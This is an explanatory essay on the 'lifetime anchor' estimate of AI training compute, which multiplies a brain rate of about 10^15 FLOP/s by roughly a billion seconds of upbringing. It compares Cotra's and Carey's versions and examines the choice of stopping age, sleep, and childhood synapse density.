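# The human brain's lifetime computation as an estimate of AI training compute

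## What is the calculation, and where does it come from?

The human brain's lifetime computation is an estimate of how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to match a human brain's activity from infancy to adulthood. The best-known version multiplies 10^15 operations per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 operations. People who forecast AI progress use this total as a rough guide to how much computing it might take to train a machine with abilities comparable to a person's. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the two factors represent and in applying an estimate for a brain to a machine.

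### Units and terms

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measure its rate, as miles measure distance and miles per hour measure speed. Many older sources write the rate as FLOPS. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the V100, a graphics chip that then cost around $10,000, at about 10^14 FLOP/s. One such chip running continuously at that rate would take about 317 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would take a little under four months.

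Quantities in this field are often uncertain by factors of ten, so people measure the gaps between them in orders of magnitude, or OOM. One OOM is a factor of ten, and a factor of two is about 0.3 OOM.

Training is how a developer gets a neural network to do a task without writing out the instructions for it. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes it as a massive amount of trial and error. The network guesses whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, the guess is checked against the photograph's label, and a small change to the network's internal wiring makes a right answer on similar pictures more likely. This repeats perhaps a million times. Every guess and adjustment uses FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute.

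Forecasters most wanted to know the training compute of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists his definition alongside three later ones in a table and acknowledges that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would involve. This vagueness has little effect on the brain calculation, because neither the brain's rate of computation nor the length of a childhood depends on how one defines transformative AI.

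### Why start from a brain?

Forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before training compute became a concern. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both made well-known forecasts of when hardware would match the brain's computing power. The standard objection is that hardware is useless without the right software. Carlsmith gives a version of this objection for machine learning, which is that training a system takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. So a forecast of when a computer will be as fast as a brain omits the larger amount of computation needed for training.

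Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so there was no record of how much computation it took. Cotra (2020) based an estimate on biology instead, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A newborn can't do science or run a company, but some people can do one or the other three decades later. A 2022 explainer of the report by the research group Epoch AI calls the brain a "proof of concept", because whatever amount of computation its "training" took is enough to produce a general intelligence. The explainer also gives reasons for focusing on computation. Computation has a standard unit, FLOP, while data and algorithms have none. Also, many of the methods that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on more hardware.

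It is much less clear when the brain's training began. One could start with the first animals that had neurons and treat every nervous system since then as part of the search that found the human one. Cotra's rough count on that basis multiplies about 10^16 seconds of evolution by around 10^25 FLOP per second for all animals together, giving 10^41 FLOP. Or one could start with the individual person and count a single upbringing. This is Cotra's lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training a transformative model takes roughly as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing into an adult's. The two counts differ by seventeen OOM. Cotra's other four hypotheses start from the brain's rate and estimate the amount of training from trends in machine learning. One of them, the genome anchor, also assumes that the model has about as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)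 as the human genome has bytes.

### The sum in the 2020 report

Cotra supposes that an intelligent human takes about a billion seconds to go from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Then:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

The rate of 10^15 comes from Carlsmith's investigation, which Open Philanthropy commissioned as part of the same effort. In this report, "brain rate" means this rate and "lifetime total" means the product.

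A year has 3.156 × 10^7 seconds, so 32 years have 1.01 × 10^9, and rounding to a billion changes the total by about one per cent. The count runs from birth to age 32, includes time asleep, and weights every second equally. Cotra notes that one might more properly start at conception, when the work of building a brain from genetic instructions begins, but that this would make no material difference. The extra nine months would add only about two per cent. The stopping age matters rather more, and Cotra supposes it to be 32 without giving a source.

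The result was striking in 2020 because it was so small. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, in the largest training run of 2019. The lifetime total was only ten times that. Cotra doubted for several reasons that a human lifetime was the right anchor, and even assuming it was, she set her median estimate about a thousand times higher than the lifetime total.

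### Carey's human-childhood milestone

Two years before Cotra, Ryan Carey multiplied the brain's rate of computation by the length of an upbringing for a somewhat different purpose. OpenAI had just estimated that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford to continue that trend and what landmarks it would pass before then. He called one of them the human-childhood milestone, the computation required to simulate a human brain for eighteen years.

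Carey spelled out what has to be true for the comparison to mean anything. Imagine an AI that has

- a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's, in its use of both computation and data;
- about as much knowledge built into its architecture;
- similar data to learn from;
- enough computation to simulate a brain for eighteen years, in enough detail to capture that brain's intellectual performance.

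Carey argued that such an AI should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can. The last item on the list is the only quantity of computation, and the only one the multiplication estimates. He had doubts about the algorithm in particular. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is about 285 years of play, so he added another milestone in which the simulated brain runs for roughly 300 years instead of eighteen.

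Carey took the brain's rate of computation from published estimates that AI Impacts had collected. Their median was 10^18 FLOP/s. The lowest was Moravec's 3 × 10^13, and the highest, 10^25, was the rate needed to simulate the brain down to its metabolism. Carey reported his totals in petaflop/s-days, which must be converted to FLOP to compare them with Cotra's. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. His median of about 7 million petaflop/s-days is 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and his low end of about 200 is 1.7 × 10^22.

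| Version | Brain rate (FLOP/s) | Years counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, lowest rate | 3 × 10^13 | 18 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Cotra | 10^15 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Carey, median rate | 10^18 | 18 | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Carey, highest rate | 10^25 | 18 | 5.7 × 10^33 |

AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment Carey knew of, had taken 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using Moravec's brain rate, this already exceeded the milestone by a factor of nine. Using the median rate, training compute still had to grow by a factor of 3,500, which would have taken under three and a half years if the OpenAI trend had continued. Using the highest rate, the trend would become unaffordable before training compute reached the milestone.

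Carey's median total is more than 500 times Cotra's, although the two calculations have the same form. Carey uses a brain rate of 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Cotra's 10^15, but counts 18 years rather than 32, which reduces the thousandfold difference by a bit less than half.

That gap arises because the estimators were measuring different things. The 10^18 figure appears in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap found three levels of detail most plausible, requiring 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the neurons' electrophysiology, and 10^25 for the metabolome. An emulation needs compute for each mechanism it copies, whether or not the brain's abilities depend on that mechanism.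 Carlsmith was estimating a smaller quantity, the compute sufficient to do what the brain does by any method.

The median of 10^18 FLOP per second is also uncertain. Carey explains it in a footnote as the compute needed to simulate 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second, using the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed description of how a nerve cell fires. But those numbers multiply to 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of the figure he gives. At that rate his total would drop to 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the gap to Cotra's would shrink from a factor of more than 500 to about 70. Carlsmith found a discrepancy in the opposite direction, since the inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom seem to use elsewhere in their chart would put the spiking network at 10^19. It seems safest to treat 10^18 as the midpoint of a set of rough guesses about simulation, accurate only to within about an order of magnitude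 even as an estimate of the compute a simulation needs.

### What the number counts

The claim that a brain performs 10^24 FLOP by age 32 can mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

Cotra's phrase "if a human brain performs ~1e15 FLOP/s" is best read as shorthand, because neurons do no floating-point arithmetic. They pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Carlsmith is explicit that his estimates do not assume the brain does anything analogous to a FLOP, and he is wary of asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain. He compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can build a bridge out of bricks, but the question has no answer until the asker says more about what they want to know.

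"The brain's computation" is shorthand for an amount of computation that would be enough to reproduce the brain's performance, which Carlsmith tried to estimate. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. An amount that is enough may still be more than the minimum needed. Carey made a similar point about simulation, which may take one or more orders of magnitude more computation than the brain itself uses.

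Multiplying the brain's rate of computation by a billion seconds gives enough compute to run a program that matches the brain for about 32 years. If the program is to learn as a person does while growing up, rather than think like an adult the whole time, the rate must include the computation the brain uses to learn. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, includes both learning and ordinary signalling between neurons. He guesses that the two together fall within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and calls the share for learning a significant source of uncertainty. The lifetime total is therefore a less reliable estimate of the compute needed to grow up than of the compute needed for 32 years of adult thought.

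Forecasters want to know how much computation it takes to train an AI, and neither reading covers that. To get an estimate, Cotra adds the premise that our architectures and optimization algorithms should be "about as efficient as human learning". This premise takes the place of Carey's first three conditions. If engineers find a learning method better than the brain's, or can build in more knowledge than a baby is born with, the requirement could fall below 10^24 FLOP. If their methods are worse, it will be higher. Cotra expected this, so she raised her median by a factor of a thousand.

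Two figures are now in use for the human lifetime anchor. One is 10^24 FLOP, the budget for matching one brain over 32 years. The other is about 10^27 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's guess at what it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, if the human lifetime is the right starting point. Epoch AI writes that plugging in the numbers for the brain suggests about 10^27 FLOP for transformative AI, but it never shows the plain product of 10^24.

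## At what age should the count stop?

The number of seconds in the multiplication depends on which person the trained system should match. Carey stopped at 18, when people have usually just left school, and treated an eighteen-year-old's intelligence as very roughly equal to an adult's. Someone who wants the system to match a doctor or an engineer would add several years of training and stop in the mid-twenties. Cotra stopped at 32, treating it as the age of peak productivity.

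The table shows how much the stopping age changes the total. Each total is 10^15 FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds since birth, with no adjustment for sleep or the extra activity of a child's brain.

| Stopping age | Whom it might stand for | Seconds | Total (FLOP) | Relative to age 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A school leaver | 5.7 × 10^8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 0.56 |
| 25 | A newly trained professional | 7.9 × 10^8 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 0.78 |
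| 32 | Cotra's person at peak productivity | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 40 | A present-day scientist at their most inventive | 1.3 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.25 |
| 60 | A person whose abilities and temperament are jointly at their best | 1.9 × 10^9 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.88 |

Using the oldest stopping age instead of the youngest multiplies the total by 60/18, or 3.3, which is about half an OOM. Carlsmith's range for the brain rate is four OOM wide, so a badly chosen age adds comparatively little error to the estimate.

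Cotra seems to have started from the round number, since she writes "1 billion seconds" with the 32 years in brackets. To get her probability distribution for training compute, she multiplied a distribution of brain rates by a fixed 10^9 seconds. That is a reasonable simplification because the total changes so little across the table, although research on when people peak gives several different answers.

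### Do people's abilities peak at about 32?

Psychologists long held that fluid intelligence, the ability to think quickly and hold information in mind, peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine (2015) found a much messier pattern in *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*. According to MIT, where Hartshorne was working, the project began with online tests in which people's face recognition and visual short-term memory both improved until their early thirties.

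Hartshorne and Germine first looked at old data from the Wechsler tests of intelligence and memory, which together measure about 30 skills. The skills peaked at very different ages. The data set was smaller than they wanted, so they picked four tasks with different peak ages and gave them to visitors to their websites, along with a test of reading other people's emotions. In all, 48,537 people took part. Raw processing speed peaked at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25, stayed level, and began to drop at around 35. The ability to judge emotions peaked in the forties or fifties, and vocabulary in the late sixties or early seventies. Hartshorne concluded that there is probably no single age at which people are best at most things.

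In these results, short-term memory is on its plateau at age 32, about fourteen years after processing speed peaks and more than thirty years before vocabulary peaks. Whether 32 seems a good stopping age depends on which skill one thinks the machine needs.

The peak ages are also less certain than they look. Vocabulary peaked in the late forties in the old Wechsler data, about two decades earlier than in the online data. The researchers suggest that older people today are better educated than their predecessors and have had jobs that involve more reading. Most such studies compare people of different ages at one time, so a difference between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old may come from when they grew up.

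Studies also disagree about when the same ability peaks. *Cognition across the Lifespan*, which fitted age curves to 45,779 people's scores, found that working memory peaked at about 20 in both sexes. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts that peak at 34, and puts the peaks of executive function (planning and switching between tasks) at 22 and memory for events at 28. *Cognition across the Lifespan* puts the peak of verbal ability at 23 for women and 39 for men, while *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, an analysis of the newest Wechsler test, puts the peak of verbal comprehension between 45 and 54. Some of this disagreement must come from differences between the tests and the samples, but any single figure is still uncertain by a decade or more.

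Two findings do fall close to 32. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled three studies that followed a total of 14,389 adults over time, which reduces the problem of comparing generations. On average, attention, language and executive function began to decline in the early thirties, while memory showed a clear decline only after 50, but individuals varied a great deal. This is probably the best support from ability tests for Cotra's age, though it concerns when some skills start to decline and gives little information about how productive people were.

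The other finding, from brain scans, is that age trends in how the brain's network is organised change direction at about 9, 32, 66 and 83. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,216 scans of people aged from zero to 90, made with a technique that traces nerve fibres through the brain. For their main analysis, they calculated 12 measures of network organisation for 3,802 neurotypical people. They then compressed the age trends in those measures into a path through three-dimensional space, repeated this 968 times with different settings, and recorded the ages at which the path most often changed direction.

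The second of those turning points does not by itself confirm the billion seconds. A turning point is an age at which the wiring starts to change in a different way, and it need not be the age at which the brain works best. One of the 12 measures, global efficiency, did peak, at age 29. It is higher when short paths connect the brain's regions. Mousley and colleagues did not measure productivity, and their method does not link an efficient network to a completed education.

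Some evidence also supports stopping at 18 or 25. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy* reports that people who finished their education at high school did best on cognitive tests at 17, and people with a bachelor's degree at 22. Both ages are close to the usual age of graduation. People may do best on tests soon after leaving full-time study, or those who stay in education may differ from those who leave, and this kind of comparison can't easily separate the two explanations. A high test score at 22 also doesn't mean that a person has learnt a profession.

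### When do scientists and inventors do their best work?

"Productivity" suggests output, which can be dated more directly than ability. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which people made great discoveries and inventions. He included the 547 people who won Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics between 1901 and 2003, dating each by the year of the research. He also included 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology, among them the inventors of Bakelite and the jet engine.

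About 14% of these achievements came before the person turned 30, 42% in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Nobody in the sample made one before 19. The average age at achievement rose by five or six years over the twentieth century, or by about eight after Jones allowed for differences between fields and countries of birth.

Some of that rise could simply reflect an older population, since a country with more 50-year-old scientists will get more discoveries from 50-year-olds. Jones separated the two effects with a model. The chance that a given achievement came from someone of age *a* is

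Pr(a) = p(a) x(a) / Σ p(a) x(a)

where p(a) is the share of the population at that age, x(a) is the average "innovation potential" of people that old, and the sum runs over all ages. He took p(a) from the United States census and so fitted the model to American innovators only. For x(a) he multiplied two S-shaped curves, one that rises as people finish their training and one that falls later in life.

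Population ageing explained about 40% of the eight-year rise. The rest came from the first curve. The innovators began active work at about 23 on average in 1900 and at about 31 by 2000. Their potential peaked at around 30 in 1900 and at nearly 40 by the end of the century. Its decline after middle age changed little.

Jones thinks the main reason is that there is more to learn. Laureates at the end of the century were about four years older when they finished their highest degree than laureates at the start. The two world wars let him test whether the training was necessary. Laureates who were between degrees when a war broke out got their doctorates about two years later than others, which suggests that they had to make up the lost study. Physics is a partial exception to the trend, but it fits the explanation. The age at which physicists made their discoveries fell early in the century,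 reached a minimum in the late 1920s, and then rose again. By the late 1920s, quantum mechanics had replaced much of the older theory, so young physicists had less to master before they could contribute.

The age of peak inventiveness rose by nearly ten years between 1900 and 2000, though people's brains can't have changed much biologically in that time. So the age of peak productivity depends on the state of knowledge as well as on the brain, and neuroscience alone can't give a fixed value for it. Cotra's 32 would have been about right for an inventor in 1900, but it is about eight years too low for one in 2000. Correcting it would raise the total computation by a quarter.

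There is a better argument for 32 than the one Cotra gives. Karnofsky focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A machine would not have to equal a scientist at the height of their career to do that, and matching a competent working scientist might be enough. Jones estimates that future great innovators become active researchers at about 31, or after roughly a billion seconds. Ordinary inventors may start at a different age, but Jones reports that their age at first patent has been rising at a similar rate, about six years per century.

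A discovery is still an imperfect marker for the end of learning. It requires money, colleagues and some luck, so a researcher may have known enough to make it years earlier. Nobel laureates are also a tiny and unusual group. Both points are reasons to treat the peak at 40 as a late estimate of when a scientist has learnt enough.

### Could the peak be as late as 60?

*When do humans reach their psychological peak* (Petrova, 2026) notes that people in modern societies often earn their highest wages and hold their most prestigious jobs between 50 and 60. On that measure of productivity, stopping at 32 is about two decades too early. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski offered an explanation for why careers peak so long after mental speed does in a 2025 paper in the journal *Intelligence*.

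Gignac and Zajenkowski gathered data on how 16 psychological traits change with age. The traits include reasoning, memory span, processing speed, knowledge, emotional intelligence and the "big five" personality traits, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability (Gignac, 2025, *Worried about turning 60*). The age trends came from 10 published studies, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*. They converted the scores to a common scale and combined them into a weighted index of overall functioning, which peaked between ages 55 and 60 and began to decline around 65.

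The answer depends partly on how the index is weighted. One version, with 55% of the weight on conventional intelligence tests and 45% on core personality traits, rose modestly through the twenties and thirties and then more steeply to a peak near 60. The other, with some of the weight on skills such as financial literacy and moral reasoning, rose steeply from 18 to 35 and more slowly after that. Stopping the count at 35 would therefore capture most of the improvement in the second version but miss the steepest part in the first. The data come largely from Western countries and mostly compare different people at different ages, so generational differences may have shaped the curves.

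This index is also hard to use for deciding how much computation a brain needs for learning, because much of the late rise comes from temperament. Conscientiousness peaks at about 65 and emotional stability at about 75, while reasoning and memory typically start to decline in the mid-twenties. People may become calmer with age because their circumstances or their bodies change, which has little to do with learning from more data. Stopping at 60 would also count nearly three decades of ordinary work as training, which is doubtful. An age of 60 is better as an upper limit than as a best guess, and even then it less than doubles the total.

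### Does it matter when the count starts?

Starting the count at conception instead of birth, as Cotra considered doing, barely changes the total. The extra nine months add 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4.2% of the total at age 18 and about 2% at age 32.

Even this is an overestimate, because it treats the embryo as having a working adult brain from the first day. Development before birth is also mostly cell biology, which the brain rate is not meant to measure. Adding a few months at the adult rate would be the wrong way to account for building a brain.

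A later start makes slightly more difference. Starting the count at six, on the view that serious education begins then, would cut the total at 32 by 19%, or 0.09 OOM. Birth is the more sensible starting point, because a child learns to see, walk and talk before six, and a system that has to match an adult needs some equivalent of most of that learning.

### Whose upbringing should it be?

The estimate multiplies the brain's rate of computation by a person's age in seconds, so it doesn't depend on what the person has learnt. By age 32, a surgeon and someone who left school at 14 have each lived for a billion seconds, and if their brains work at the same rate, their totals are equal. Choosing a different reference person therefore changes the result only through that person's age, unless the estimate also counts other people's brains.

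If the reference is an average person, a natural stopping age is between 18 and 25, which gives a total of 5.7 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is a fair figure for ordinary adult competence but a poor one for a machine that is supposed to advance science, because most 25-year-olds could not do that, and more years of brain computation alone would not make them able to.

A selected expert is closer to what Cotra meant by "an intelligent human". Stopping between 31 and 40, as Jones's data suggest, gives about 1.0 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But this picks the expert in hindsight. Suppose that only one in a thousand people who set out on a career reaches the required level, and that nobody can tell in advance who will. That one success then takes a thousand lifetimes of computation, or 10^27 FLOP. A forecaster should count the other 999 if training a model is similarly unpredictable, so that one run can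 fail where another with the same budget succeeds, for reasons the developer can't foresee. If similar runs give similar results, one lifetime is the right amount.

The third candidate is the age at which the fastest learners made their major contributions. If the brain is proof that some amount of computation is enough, the most useful figure is the smallest amount that has ever worked. Dirac and Einstein both made major contributions at 26, and 7% of Jones's sample had made theirs by that age. Twenty-six years come to 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, only a fifth less than Cotra's figure. Even stopping at 19, the age below which Jones found no one, gives 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP. However, very fast learners may have started with unusual brains or teachers, so the amount that was enough for them may not be enough for a developer who doesn't know how to reproduce those advantages.

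All three options use one person as a stand-in for the machine, and Jones's work gives a reason to doubt that this is suitable if the goal is to automate all of science. He describes training time as breadth of expertise multiplied by the distance to the frontier of knowledge. As the frontier recedes, people can study for longer or specialise, and he finds signs of both. Inventors now work in larger teams and are less likely to change fields between patents. A 32-year-old researcher therefore knows a much smaller part of science than a machine would need to do everyone's research.

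As a rough illustration, if covering science took a thousand specialists, a machine would need their shared 18 years of general upbringing only once, plus the 14 years each specialist spends on a different subject. That makes 14,018 years of brain activity, or 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 400 times Cotra's total. The figure is surely too high for a thousand specialists, because many of them learn the same mathematics and methods, and a machine that had mastered one subject might learn the next one faster. But even a tenth of it would change the estimate far more than any choice of age in the table.

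## How do sleep and brain growth change the count?

The standard calculation assumes an adult brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s day and night from birth to age 32. Neither Cotra, in her passage on the lifetime anchor, nor Carey, in his account of the human-childhood milestone, mentions sleep. People spend well over a third of those years asleep, which is a reason to lower the total. But a young child's brain has more connections than an adult's and uses more energy, which is a reason to raise it. Each correction is smaller than a factor of two, and with reasonable numbers they partly cancel.

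### How many of the billion seconds are waking seconds?

The billion seconds in 32 years include time spent asleep. How much of that time a person is awake depends on how much people typically sleep at each age. The table uses round figures for sleep, near the middle of the ranges that sleep specialists usually recommend.

| Age | Sleep per day (hours) | Waking years | Sleeping years |
|---|---|---|---|
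| 0–1 | 14.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1–3 | 12.5 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 3–10 | 10.5 | 3.94 | 3.06 |
| 10–17 | 9.5 | 4.23 | 2.77 |
| 17–32 | 8 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Total | | 19.5 | 12.5 |

By age 32, a person has been awake for about 19.5 years, or 6.2 × 10^8 seconds. They need another 12 years of waking time to reach a billion waking seconds, which takes until about age 50 if they are awake 16 hours a day. Many people sleep less than specialists recommend, but sleeping an hour less every night from birth would add only 1.3 waking years by age 32, or about 7%.

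Sleep could lower the lifetime total by at most 39%, or about 0.2 OOM. If only waking seconds count, the total falls from 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to 6.2 × 10^23.

### How active is the sleeping brain?

Sleep alternates between rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, in which the brain's electrical activity resembles that of a waking person, and non-REM sleep, which ranges from light sleep to deep, slow-wave sleep. Non-REM sleep makes up 75–80% of human sleep after infancy, according to *Shorter sleep durations in adolescents reduce power density*. *Energy paradox in REM sleep* describes the brain as highly active throughout sleep, with neurons firing in different rhythms from those of waking life.

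Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure that activity by following a radioactive tracer to show how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, each region takes up. Early PET studies found that glucose use falls steadily from waking through light sleep to deep sleep, according to *Sleep neuroimaging*. The fall was greater in frontal than in temporal areas, and greater still in the thalamus and basal ganglia, which lie deep in the brain. In REM sleep, glucose use was about the same as in waking or higher. *How Energy Supports Our Brain to Yield Consciousness* reports that in non-REM sleep, the brain's overall glucose use falls by 12–44% and its oxygen use by 25–40%.

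These numbers allow a rough estimate of how a sleeping second compares with a waking one. Suppose that non-REM sleep takes up 77.5% of the night and lowers the brain's energy use by 30%, and that REM sleep costs the same as being awake. Then a sleeping second uses

0.775 × 0.70 + 0.225 = 0.77

times as much energy as a waking second. The two ends of the glucose range, 12% and 44%, give 0.91 and 0.66.

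The brain also uses energy for things other than signalling, so firing rates are a more direct check, although the available recordings come from animals. In the recordings described in *Global sleep homeostasis reflects temporally and spatially integrated local cortical neuronal activity*, neurons fired more in waking than in non-REM sleep in every channel of every animal, and REM sleep was usually in between. Firing was lower in non-REM sleep mainly because neurons repeatedly fell silent together for short periods. *Neuronal firing rates diverge during REM and homogenize during non-REM* analysed recordings from the frontal cortex of rats and divided the neurons into five groups by how fast they normally fire. When the rats passed from non-REM to REM sleep, the average rate rose by 25–54%, depending on the group. So in non-REM sleep these neurons fired at roughly 65–80% of their rate in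 REM sleep, which is similar to the difference in energy use.

*Sequential Neural Activity in Primary Motor Cortex during Sleep* found that most neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys also slowed down in slow-wave sleep. The study can't show how active neurons are in REM sleep, because it identified REM sleep partly by neurons firing faster than their waking average.

A sleep weight expresses the brain's computation in a second of sleep as a fraction of its computation in a waking second. A weight of 0 leaves sleep out, and a weight of 1 counts sleeping and waking seconds equally, as Cotra's multiplication does. Energy use and firing rates both suggest a weight of about three-quarters.

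### Is that activity part of learning?

The best reason to count the brain's activity during sleep, which a learning machine might not need, is that sleep seems to be part of how animals learn. In rats, cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, tend to fire together during sleep if they fired together earlier while the rat was exploring a place. Many researchers think this replay helps make memories last. Another hypothesis is that a day's learning strengthens synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and that sleep weakens them again so that the brain can keep learning. If either idea is right, a simulated brain that did not sleep would learn less than a real one.

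DiNuzzo and Nedergaard (2017), in *Brain Energetics During the Sleep-Wake Cycle*, note that the brain still uses a substantial amount of energy during sleep, despite the loss of consciousness. They propose that the brain uses this energy for internally generated activity and for keeping its networks in balance.

Another reason to count sleep is to treat brains and machines consistently. A model's training compute includes every pass through the data, and developers sometimes use the same data more than once. If the brain goes over the day's experience again at night, leaving out those repeats would make its total harder to compare with a model's.

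One argument for leaving sleep out of the count is that a sleeping person takes in almost no new information, and some of what the brain does at night is maintenance. *The myth of the metabolic baseline* describes a hypothesis that the brain runs down its glycogen, a small reserve of stored glucose, while awake and restocks it in non-REM sleep. DiNuzzo and Nedergaard describe changes in how fluid drains from the spaces between brain cells. A computer needs neither process. Animals may also need sleep because they can't reorganise their memories while using them to get around. A machine could learn from each example as soon as it arrived.

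That last point is a good reason to think that another learning method could do without sleep. But the lifetime total is meant to estimate the computation that the brain's own method takes, before any adjustment for better or worse methods. So a weight of 0 for sleep is hard to defend. A weight between one-half and one fits the evidence better, with the lower end allowing for some of the brain's activity during sleep being maintenance rather than learning.

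Discounting the hours spent asleep may correct for sleep twice. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing rate depends on how often a typical synapse receives a signal, which Cotra gives as roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. If that average already covers both day and night, the sleeping hours need no further discount. For an adult, the mistake would lower the total by only about 8%, which is small compared with the twentyfold range in the average.

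### What do waking hours measure?

Waking time is the right thing to count if one wants to know how much experience a person learns from. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has popularised a calculation of this kind. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for a total of 16,000 hours. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibres, and he supposes that each fibre carries about 10 bytes per second. Then:

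16,000 hours × 3,600 s/hour × 2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bytes/s ≈ 10^15 bytes

LeCun uses the result to argue that a young child has taken in more data through the eyes than a large language model gets from text.

LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours by age four is about right, since the sleep hours in the table above imply 16,800. But the brain also runs during sleep, so multiplying the brain rate by 16,000 hours would leave out more than half of the roughly 35,000 hours in four years. The match between his 10^15 bytes and the brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a coincidence, because bytes measure the size of the input and FLOP measure the work done on it.

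Input and computation can also vary separately. A child born blind gets almost no input through the optic nerves, yet can grow up to think as well as anyone else. Their brain presumably does about as much computing as other children's.

Cotra uses the same billion seconds for a lifetime's computation and a lifetime's experience. She expects machines to need more than the lifetime total partly because they already learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. She estimates that a person would need about 100 billion seconds to read that much, or 100 lifetimes of experience. If we count only the 6.2 × 10^8 seconds that a person is awake before age 32, GPT-3's text comes to about 160 lifetimes, which makes her point slightly stronger.

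### Does a child have more synapses than an adult?

Assuming a constant adult rate overstates a newborn's computation. The brain weighs about 27% of its adult weight at birth and about 80% by age two, according to *Brain fuel utilization in the developing brain*. After that, the constant rate understates a child's computation, because children have more synapses than adults. Carlsmith's estimate depends partly on the number of synapses in an adult brain, which he puts at 10^14 to 10^15. By the same reasoning, matching a brain with twice as many synapses that received signals equally often would take twice as much computation.

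Peter Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar published some of the best-known counts of human synapses in 1997. *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex* (Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues, 2014) cites them for a peak in synapse density at around age five. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, which also cites Huttenlocher, puts the peak at two to three years. The estimates may differ partly because brain regions mature at different times. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* (Karbowski, 2012) compiles data from earlier studies in which density peaks at about one year in the visual cortex and about three and a half years in the frontal and temporal cortex.

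Huttenlocher's work also had little data for the later part of the 32 years. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) point out in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex* that only one of its brains, a 19-year-old's, came from someone between 15 and 32. Researchers had nonetheless come to assume that the pruning of surplus synapses was over by the end of puberty.

Petanjek and colleagues counted dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex of people who had died at ages from newborn to 91. Spines are small knobs on a neuron's branches, and most of the synapses that excite the neuron sit on them. Spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level. It began to fall around puberty, kept falling through the twenties and settled at about age 30. The branches reach their adult length in the third year of life, so a higher density after that age means that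 the neuron has more spines in total.

The whole brain may not have two or three times as many synapses in childhood. The study covered only the prefrontal cortex, and Petanjek and colleagues say that most evidence shows this region producing the largest surplus and pruning it most slowly. The sample was also small. The main comparison of age groups included 11 people aged 15 months to 28 years and 16 people over 30. Karbowski's data suggest a smaller surplus. The three regions of cortex he covers have 1.5 to 1.9 times the adult synaptic density at age three and a half, and 0.85 to 1.4 times by age 12.

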